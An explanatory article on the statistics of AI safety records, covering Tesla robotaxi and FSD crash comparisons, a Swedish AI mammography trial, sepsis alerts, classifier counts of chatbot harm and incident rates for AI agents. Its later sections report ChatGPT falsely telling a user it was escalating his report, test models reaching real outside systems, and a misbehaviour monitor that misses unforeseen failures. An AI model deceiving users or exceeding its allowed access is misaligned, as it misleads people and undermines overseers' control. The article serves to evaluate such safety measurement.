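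If nine injury crashes is the right expectation, chance alone would very rarely produce a record of zero. However, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a federal filing about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas in September. A passenger alleged that they had sought medical care, and the filing lists a minor injury with hospitalization. Tesla may not count hitting a pothole as a crash. One injury crash would still be a good result if nine were expected, but the IIHS baseline for Austin implies only about 4.4 over that distance. With 4.4 expected, chance alone would produce one or none about 7% of the time.

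Tesla then announced 10 million autonomous miles in December. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total includes supervised driving or testing before the service opened. To reach it with driverless miles alone, the fleet would have had to average nearly twice the mileage of its best week up to mid-October. The count of 43 known crashes stops in September, so dividing it by 10 million miles would give an incorrect rate of 4.3 crashes per million miles.

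Outsiders can now sort Tesla's robotaxi crashes by severity, as IIHS did with Waymo's. But *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records on Tesla's driver-assistance system as still redacted. Outsiders also still can't tell how many robotaxi crashes the monitors and remote operators prevented. Motorhead found five crashes with a remote operator driving. In two of them, Tesla had not marked a remote operator on the form, so without the narratives they would have looked like ordinary software crashes.

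### Comparing the mix of crashes

Jang's study compares the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, so it doesn't need mileage and can include every company that files federal reports. A language model sorted the 828 automated-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang then compared each category's share of the automated-car crashes with its share of the human-driver crashes, and accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

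Two differences held. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times).

The single-vehicle result is more reliable than the turning-crash result. The model classified only 74% of crashes correctly overall, but it tended to overcount single-vehicle crashes, so their true share is probably even lower. Turning crashes are harder to check because the fixed fields on the federal form don't record which way the vehicles were heading. Jang tried counting every crash with a left turn or U-turn as a turning crash. The driverless share then stayed below the human share in the main comparisons, but rose above it when Jang reweighted the human data to match the conditions in which automated cars drive.

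Neither result shows who crashes less. Suppose human drivers and two fleets each drive 10 million miles:

| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning crashes | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Other crashes | 80 | 9 | 180 |
| All crashes | 100 | 10 | 200 |
| Turning crashes as a share of all | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Turning crashes make up half as large a share of each fleet's crashes as they do of human drivers' crashes. But Fleet A crashes a tenth as often as human drivers, and Fleet B crashes twice as often. Fleet B's share is low only because it has so many other crashes.

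Severity has the same limitation. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driver crashes injured someone. Excluding empty taxis narrows that gap by about 42%. The remaining gap suggests that driverless crashes are milder, but a fleet with milder crashes could still crash very often.

Jang gets closer to driving quality with a method called quasi-induced exposure. In a rear-end crash, the driver behind usually makes the mistake, and the vehicle in front is more or less whichever one happened to be there. The number of times a type of vehicle gets hit can therefore stand in for how much it drives:

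*striking ratio = crashes in which it hit the vehicle ahead ÷ crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind*

The ratio is 1 for human drivers, but it was 0.121 for driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Excluding the dominant operator gives a similar ratio, 0.143, but widens the interval to between 0 and 0.45.

The method fails if the cars cause other drivers to rear-end them, for example by braking abruptly. Those crashes would increase the denominator and make the ratio look better even if the cars were no better at following traffic. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. That is only mildly reassuring, since a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when it is hit. But abrupt braking would have to make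 driverless cars about eight times as likely to be hit per mile to explain the whole difference.

The IIHS mileage data make that very unlikely for Waymo, because other vehicles rear-end its taxis no more often per mile than they rear-end human-driven cars, and probably less often. Waymo's striking ratio, calculated from the IIHS counts of rear-end crashes, is 0.15, which is close to Jang's.

Tesla's 17 narratives include five crashes in which someone ran into the back of the robotaxi and none in which the robotaxi ran into the vehicle ahead. If both kinds were equally likely, all five would be of the first kind about once in 32 times. This is mildly encouraging about how the supervised cars follow traffic, but it doesn't show how well they avoid poles, chains and curbs. Crashes into those objects make up a large part of Tesla's list, partly because the 2025 reporting rule exempts many minor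 bumps by other drivers but not these crashes.

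## Separating the AI's effect from the people who use it

Most AI systems work through a person. A radiologist decides whether to act on a program's warning about a mammogram, and a driver decides when to take the wheel back from driver-assistance software. The results therefore depend on both the system and the person using it. An alert driver can prevent crashes that the software would have caused, and a doctor who ignores good warnings can make a useful program look worthless.

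People also choose where to use AI. Drivers may switch it on only where the road is easy, and the hospitals that buy it may have more staff than those that don't. A comparison of cases with and without AI therefore mixes two things:

*observed difference = AI's effect + difference that would have existed anyway*

The AI's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same cases without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers need a comparison group that didn't use the AI and whose results are close to what the users' results would have been without it.

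### Tesla's eightfold advantage

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver-assistance software that follows a route to a chosen destination. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the driver's job as monitoring the car and intervening when needed.

Tesla's leaders have said that FSD makes a car up to ten times safer than a human driver. The company's North American figures from February 2026, which appear in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, imply a factor of eight:

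| | Miles per major collision | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle, by Tesla's estimate | 660,000 | |
| Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 855,000 | 1.3 times as far |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.2 million | 2.6 times as far |
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.3 million | 2.4 times as far |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. The three steps multiply to about eight, but only the last compares modern Teslas with FSD on and off. The other two would exist even without the software. Tesla calls the comparison within its fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one. Even so, Motorhead reports that in November 2026 Tesla was still claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

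Vehicle age accounts for much of the rest. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished.

Tesla defines major crashes differently for its own cars and for the average vehicle. It counts its own collisions as major when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the national figure, it counts vehicles in police-reported crashes after which a passenger vehicle needed a tow, and many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety regulator, calculated for Reuters that using airbag crashes for both groups reduced an earlier claim of a tenfold difference to about threefold.

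If the mismatch is still that large, the eightfold advantage falls to about two and a half times. That correction may be too large, because Tesla's count can include crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fired. But the mismatch clearly favours Tesla, and federal data on airbag crashes were available.

Tesla also lacks national crash rates that separate highways from other roads the way its own data do, so it assumes that the average vehicle's crashes are split between highways and other roads in the same proportion as those of manually driven Teslas. Its "US average" for highways is therefore based partly on data from Teslas.

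### The same cars with FSD on and off

Tesla published much better data to support its application for European approval. Its *Article 39* dashboard gives miles and collisions for North America from January to October 2025. It compares cars using FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. The company reports that it spent several months auditing the figures with the Dutch vehicle authority.

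| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |

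Drivers use FSD disproportionately on highways, which have the fewest crashes per mile. Reweighting by road type corrects for this, as reweighting did for Waymo's busy districts. At the manual rates, cars driving FSD's mix of roads would have had about 752 major collisions. Cars using FSD had 382, or 49% fewer. Road type explains part of the 61% difference, but FSD keeps a large advantage on every type of road.

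The mix of roads also affects trends. Motorhead notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the rates in the table, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7%, even if the cars drove as well as before on each type of road.

Matching on road type doesn't make the miles equally hard. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, and that the results are not causal estimates. Suppose city streets have easy miles, with 0.5 major collisions per million, and hard miles, with 2 per million. Drivers whose miles are 80% easy will have 0.8 collisions per million. If they use software that drives exactly as safely as they do, but 95% of the miles they use it for are easy, the rate with the software on will be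 0.575. That rate is 28% lower, even though the software doesn't prevent any collisions.

Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, gives the real example of sun glare, which makes driving more dangerous for people and reportedly also makes FSD switch off. Koopman adds that owners who pay for FSD may be older or more careful than other Tesla owners, or may live near better roads.

### Who gets the credit for a takeover

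Drivers who take over from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in time prevent crashes that would otherwise be on its record, as do the safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis. The crash record can therefore be used to judge whether the car and its supervisor are safe together, but not how the software would do alone.

Tesla's European tests suggest how much the drivers may matter. The company trained its test drivers to intervene as little as possible. On local streets, automatic emergency braking fired 683 times per million miles with FSD on, and 654 times when ordinary owners drove manually. In North America, where ordinary owners supervised FSD, it fired 56 times per million miles on local streets with FSD on, and 344 times with manual driving.

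American owners may be taking over before an emergency develops, or avoiding FSD altogether. But European streets may also be harder for the software, and the European figure comes from just 37 events in 54,000 miles. On other European roads, emergency braking was 70% to 97% less frequent with FSD on, although the highway and arterial results come from a combined total of five events.

Tesla also reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of European testing. At their usual rate, manually driven Teslas in Europe would have only about 0.2 major collisions over that distance, so there would probably have been none even without FSD.

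Another question is how long FSD remains responsible after a driver takes over. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. Koopman argues that a surprised driver can need more than five seconds to regain control, and that the shorter window leaves out crashes FSD helped to cause. It probably does leave out some, but is unlikely to explain FSD's whole 49% advantage. Eliminating that advantage would require reclassifying about 350 major collisions from manual driving to FSD, nearly doubling FSD's total.

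Tesla's data may omit some severe crashes. In a June 2026 letter, two US senators point out that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Such omissions make Teslas look safer relative to the average US vehicle. They matter less when comparing FSD with manual driving in Teslas, because crashes can go missing from both groups in the same way, unless FSD's crashes are more often severe enough to destroy the equipment.

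Koopman concluded in November 2025 that nothing useful followed from Tesla's figures, and that a fair comparison might show FSD to be either more or less dangerous. The later data resolve the objections about old cars and road types, but not those about which drivers use FSD and when. The European Transport Safety Council's letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* cites independent research by IIHS and its sister institute that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, although that research concerns such systems in general. The 49% is best read as an upper estimate, and the true effect may be far smaller.

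The dispute has moved to Europe. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla showed Swedish and Dutch regulators figures that researchers told Reuters were misleading. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in September Tesla claimed 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD than in manually driven Teslas over 63 million miles in five European countries. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is an improvement, but European owners also choose when to switch FSD on.

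### What a matched comparison would need

A fair comparison would use similar drivers in the same car models, on the same roads, at the same hours and in the same weather. It would define a crash the same way in both cases and record every takeover. Even then, drivers might respond to something the data don't contain, such as how confusing the junction ahead looks.

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. A carmaker could offer a free year of the software to randomly chosen owners, then compare all their crashes, with the software on or off, with those of owners who did not get the offer. The comparison would not depend on which miles drivers chose to use the software for or how many seconds before a crash they took over.

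If the owners used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, their total crashes would fall by 15%. Tesla's cars in America average about 10,000 miles a year each, with about 0.5 major collisions per million miles. At those rates, a one-year experiment would need roughly 130,000 owners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Tesla has more than three million cars in the country, so the experiment is feasible. It would measure the effect of giving people FSD, including any carelessness it encourages, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

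### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

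In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read it, or two if the score was 10. These radiologists could see the program's results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

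Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The higher sensitivity therefore didn't come with more false alarms.

The rates imply about 82 interval cancers and about 340 cancers found at screening with AI, compared with about 93 and 260 without it. Only about a third of the gain in sensitivity comes from fewer interval cancers. The rest comes from extra cancers found at screening, which are weaker evidence of benefit.

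Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, were 12% less common with AI. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% lower to 18% higher. That range includes zero, so the reduction is not statistically significant.

The trial was designed only to test non-inferiority, meaning that a new method is at worst slightly worse than the old one. Researchers choose a margin in advance, here a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, and the new method passes if the whole confidence interval lies below it. The AI passed narrowly. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have extended to a 33% higher rate and the AI would have failed.

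Non-inferiority is a sensible goal when the new method has another advantage. Here most mammograms needed one radiologist instead of two, and many health services are short of radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also reports encouraging results by cancer type, with 16% fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group and 27% fewer of the invasive types that tend to be more aggressive. These figures break down an already small number of cases, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

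The AI group also had a different rule for how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the trial measured the combined effect of the program and that rule, as Swedish radiologists used them. A clinic where one tired radiologist accepts whatever the program suggests might get a different result. The trial also doesn't show whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

### How a useful prediction spoils its own record

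Randomization is even more valuable when an AI predicts something that people then try to prevent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 will deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
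| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| All who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |
| Precision | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate. Both measures get worse although the model flagged exactly the same people and 40 of them escaped harm. The hospital's records list those 40 as false alarms. In general, if *s* is the true sensitivity, *p* the true precision and *t* the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents:

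*observed sensitivity = s(1 − t) ÷ (1 − st)*

*observed precision = p(1 − t)*

If the treatment is perfect, *t* is 1 and both measures fall to zero. A hospital that judged the model by these measures might switch off a tool that was saving lives.

Retraining the model on the new records can do more damage. The patients it used to flag now tend to recover, so the new version may rate them as low risk and stop flagging them. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a similar error in a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had given them more intensive care.

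The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, of whom 60 would die with full treatment. If doctors lose hope and withdraw treatment from all of them, all 100 may die, and the model's precision will appear to be 100% instead of 60%.

### Getting an honest record

The cleanest remedy is to run the model on one group of patients without showing anyone its alerts. In the example, hiding the alerts for 1,000 patients would reveal the model's true sensitivity of 80% and precision of 40%. Another 1,000 patients with visible alerts would have 60 deteriorations instead of 100, so the benefit is 40 fewer deteriorations. If patients are randomly assigned to the two groups, one study can measure both how well the model predicts deterioration and how much its alerts help.

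Hiding an alert is easy to defend before a tool goes live or while doctors don't know whether it helps, but much harder once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives. Hospitals can then introduce the tool ward by ward, in random order, so the wards still waiting provide the comparison. Every ward eventually gets the tool, but researchers have to allow for other changes over the same months, such as a winter wave of infections.

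When neither is possible, analysts can try to adjust for the treatment. They record which flagged patients received it and use similar untreated patients to estimate what would have happened without it. But doctors usually treat the patients who look sickest, and may notice things that never enter the record. The untreated patients will then be healthier than the treated ones were before treatment, and the estimate will make the AI model look less accurate than it is.

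### Sepsis alerts in use

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target for these tools because early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a widely used sepsis model. In a 2021 study, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

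Successful treatment can't plausibly explain such a poor record, so the model really was missing most cases. If its true sensitivity were 80%, doctors would have had to prevent about 88% of the sepsis cases it flagged for the measured sensitivity to fall to 33%. With that many cases prevented, nearly every alert would have had to be correct to produce the observed precision of 12%.

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether patients do better. In a 2024 study, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues measured patient outcomes for COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that warned nurses of possible sepsis in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. They compared 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after the alerts began, using the earlier trend to forecast what would have happened without the alerts. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast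 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%.

That is promising, but other changes at the same time could have contributed, and the period before the alerts included much of the COVID-19 pandemic. The alerts might also have changed who got the diagnosis. If 100 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, and alerts then lead doctors to diagnose 100 more patients with milder sepsis, all of whom survive, the death rate falls from 10% to 9.1% even though the same number of people die.

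A trial by Arabi and colleagues, also published in 2024, avoided that problem by counting deaths among all patients on a ward, whether or not they had sepsis. It introduced electronic sepsis alerts in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with 60,055 patients. Before a ward's turn came, the system generated alerts but staff could not see them. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23% lower). The alerts came from a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, so the trial is better evidence for prompting staff to act than for any particular machine-learning model.

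## Counting harm from chatbots and AI agents

Nobody keeps a record of the harm chatbots do that is comparable to hospitals' records of patient deaths. The harm usually happens after the conversation, where the provider can't see it, and the person affected may never tell anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and died at 29. A death like hers can be counted as chatbot-related harm only if somebody learns about the conversations, and even then it is hard to say what difference the chatbot made.

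People also disagree about what counts as harm. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to distressed users agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Automated counts also depend on the detection method. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of conversations from five chatbots, found toxic replies in 3.0% of them with one method and 5.8% with another.

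People use the same chatbot for many purposes, and a rate per conversation averages over all of them. If students come back in September and double the number of conversations with non-medical questions, the rate of dangerous medical advice per conversation falls by half, though patients get the same advice as before. Human baselines are also rare, because someone who talks to a chatbot late at night might otherwise have turned to a friend, a helpline, a web search or nobody, and no one records how often friends give bad advice.

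Counts of harm from chatbots come from three main sources:

| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Is exposure known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers run on real conversations | Messages that look risky | Harm that leaves no sign in the text | Yes, at least to the provider |
| User reports and lawsuits | Complaints and alleged injuries | People who never complain or sue | Only if the provider publishes its usage |
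| Collections of news reports | Events that journalists covered | Private or unremarkable harm | No |

### OpenAI's estimates

A classifier is a program, often a language model, that labels conversations matching some description, such as signs of suicidal planning. In October 2025, OpenAI used automated detection to produce the best-known estimates of this kind. The last column below applies them to the 800 million weekly users the company announced that month.

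| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

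To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often matching conversations appeared in real use. It called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved. The announcement does not include the number of conversations analysed or the detection system's error rates.

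OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, but gave no new estimates of how many show these signs. If the shares had stayed the same, growth in users alone would have raised the number with signs of suicidal planning to about 1.35 million.

A later estimate might also be higher because detection improved. OpenAI has since worked on recognising harmful intent that becomes clear only across several conversations. Finding more of these cases would raise the count even if users were no more distressed than before.

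None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. Many people are distressed before they open a chatbot. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many suicidal users even if it never made anyone worse. The 5% can't serve as a baseline for the 0.15%, because it covers a year rather than a week and relies on what people tell an interviewer rather than what they happen to type.

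Evaluators learn more from how often the chatbot responds badly to these users. OpenAI estimated that a model update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. It didn't publish the rates before or after, so outsiders can't tell how many bad responses remained. A bad response also doesn't necessarily injure the user. To estimate how much harm the chatbot causes, researchers would need to know how similar people fare without it, ideally from a randomized trial.

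### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier makes mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 0.15% of conversations are truly at risk, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 100,000 conversations:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk | 150 | 135 |
| Not at risk | 99,850 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,134 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of conversations, more than seven times the true share, and only about 12% of its flags are right. An analyst who knows the error rates can work back to the true share:

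*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Here that gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.15%. But the answer depends heavily on the specificity. The next table shows how the answer changes if the analyst assumes 99% and the true specificity is slightly different.

| Actual specificity | Conversations flagged | Analyst's estimate of the true 0.15% |
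|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1.23% | 0.26% |
| 99.0% | 1.13% | 0.15% |
| 99.1% | 1.03% | 0.04% |
| 99.2% | 0.93% | Below zero |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point would either nearly double the estimate or cut it by about three-quarters. Sensitivity matters much less, since the estimate would fall only to 0.13% if sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%.

OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't say whether it corrected its published shares for them. If 0.15% was the uncorrected share of users flagged, the system wrongly flagged at most about 0.15% of users. An error rate that low is hard to achieve, because a person who sends 100 messages a week gives the classifier 100 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, independently each time, it would wrongly flag about 1% of such users each week.

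A classifier's specificity can also change from one product to another. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested ways of detecting worrying features in chatbots' replies, including claims to have a physical body. In conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, a language model flagged 26.7% of replies for such claims, perhaps because it counted stage directions in role-play as literal claims. Error rates measured on one chatbot therefore can't safely be used to correct a count from another.

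### Checking the classifier by hand

People can review a sample of conversations to measure the errors directly. Reviewing random harmless conversations is an expensive way to do it, since it would take about 38,000 of them to pin down a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point. It is much cheaper to review the flags and use precision, the share of them that are right:

*true share = flagged share × precision ÷ sensitivity*

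In the example, reviewing all 1,134 flags would show that 135 were correct. Reviewing a random sample of them would take even less work and would give an estimate of the precision.

In the example, the classifier missed 15 cases among nearly 99,000 unflagged conversations, or about one in 6,600, so a reviewer could read thousands and find none. A study can't measure sensitivity if its reviewers read only the flagged conversations. For this reason, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* doesn't estimate how common its risk factors are among users generally.

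In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing which ones a classifier had flagged, and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The classifier had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its specificity was therefore about 99.2%, but only six of its 11 flags were correct.

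The sample was too small to support a precise correction. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 98.1% to 99.7%. In a separate batch of 10,000 conversations, the same classifier flagged 2.24%. Even if it missed nothing, the true share in that batch could be between 0.35% and 1.95%.

The study's main outcome was whether Ash gave people at risk a crisis hotline or similar help. Across 20,000 conversations, the researchers found three about self-harm in which it had not. Those three failures can produce very different rates:

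| Denominator | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations sampled | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations the classifier flagged | 800 | 0.38% |
| Confirmed cases that Ash's separate safety filter had missed | 80 | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38%, but at least 264 of the 800 flagged conversations involved no risk. The 3.75% better measures how the chatbot itself performed when the filter failed. Neither figure measures the chance that the whole system fails someone at risk, which is what a suicidal user would most want to know.

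Only six of the 600 conversations in the random sample involved any risk. All six people received crisis resources, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% for all 600 conversations, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because so few of them involved risk. The study also did not measure whether the people who received a hotline number came to harm.

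Repeated messages can make a count look more precise than it is, because a confidence interval that treats each message as independent is too narrow. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched a public collection of chats for users' hostile messages, and 37.4% of the flagged messages were repeats. Much of the collection came from people testing and comparing chatbots, so the rates found in it may not hold for ordinary use.

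### Complaints and lawsuits

User reports can reveal harm that leaves no trace in a conversation, but only if they reach someone who counts them. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for OpenAI to review. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a classifier could have counted the episode even though ChatGPT did not escalate his report.

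Companies can add other channels, such as alerts to parents when a teenager's conversations suggest self-harm. Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, points out that outsiders don't know how often ChatGPT's alerts fail to go out or how long they take to arrive. A count of alerts would miss the cases in which one should have gone out but didn't.

Lawsuits can provide far more detail about a single case, including chat logs that would otherwise stay private. They are a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because few injured people sue and the claims are untested at first. Their timing also depends on lawyers and courts. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI reported that a California court had joined several mental-health cases into one proceeding, and that plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new ones. A sudden rise in filings after that would not show that ChatGPT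 had become more dangerous.

### Why more news reports don't mean a higher rate

Two public collections cover incidents involving many AI systems. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that finds and sorts news articles automatically. It covers both incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could have led to harm.

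Both are useful for learning what kinds of failure happen, but neither has a measure of exposure. The number of incidents they collect is roughly

*reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share that the press reports*

Suppose a chatbot has 400 million users one year and seriously harms 10 in every million, and journalists report one case in 100. The next year it has 800 million users and seriously harms 5 in every million, but public interest has grown and journalists report one case in 40.

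| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 million | 800 million |
| People harmed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmed per million users | 10 | 5 |
| Incidents in the news | 40 | 100 |

News reports of harm can rise by 150% while the rate of harm falls by half. Reports can also fall while the rate rises, if journalists lose interest in a kind of harm that has become common. Dividing the number of reports by the number of users would correct for growth in use but not for changes in coverage. Legal duties to report serious incidents could make coverage more consistent, but calculating a rate would still require someone to publish how much the systems are used.

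### AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by running programs, editing files or using websites. Their failures are in some ways easier to count than a chatbot's, because developers can log each action, and a deleted file is easier to define than psychological harm. Developers disclosed several real incidents in 2026 but did not always say how many runs or tasks the incidents were drawn from.

When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, it also gave the total number of runs it had reviewed. Willison (2026) quotes its count of three incidents, involving six runs, out of 141,006. By September, the company had found a fourth incident after scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

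The first total gives a rate of one incident per 47,000 runs, and the second gives one per 120 million transcripts. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 even though the number of incidents rose. Anthropic explains that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without access. The most informative denominator would therefore be the number of runs with a working connection, rather than either total. Even the resulting rate would not apply directly to customers, because the tests ran without the safeguards in released models.

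The number of incidents found also depended on how hard people looked. Willison notes that Anthropic checked its logs after a similar incident at OpenAI, and that one of the four cases happened in January but went unnoticed until August.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running agent after failures that its tests had missed, but doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

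OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes closer to an incident rate. The company took records of its employees' work with coding agents, had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor graded 0.01% of the results as severity 3, the same rate as for the previous model, and none as severity 4. There is no human baseline, because nobody knows how many times per thousand tasks programmers overwrite a colleague's work or ignore an instruction.

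At a rate this low, every flag from a monitor with 99.99% specificity could be false, so someone has to check the flags. Missed cases are harder to rule out. The monitor caught 97.6% of severity 3 cases in a test on 21 real transcripts. OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a failure nobody had foreseen. The monitor still gave 95% of severity 3 cases a grade of at least 2, but graded fewer than half of them as 3. Staff mainly review grades 3 and 4, so they could overlook many failures of a new kind.

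### Real use and simulated tests

Failure rates in tests can be hundreds of times higher than in real use, because developers choose difficult cases. In a test built from challenging conversations, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses broke OpenAI's harassment policy. The company estimated that in typical conversations, 0.056% of turns would break the policy before any other safeguards were applied.

News reports sometimes confuse test failure rates with failure rates in ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI's new model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported this as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. OpenAI had warned that these error rates did not represent average use, and the test graded responses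 on several conditions, not just whether they mentioned a helpline.

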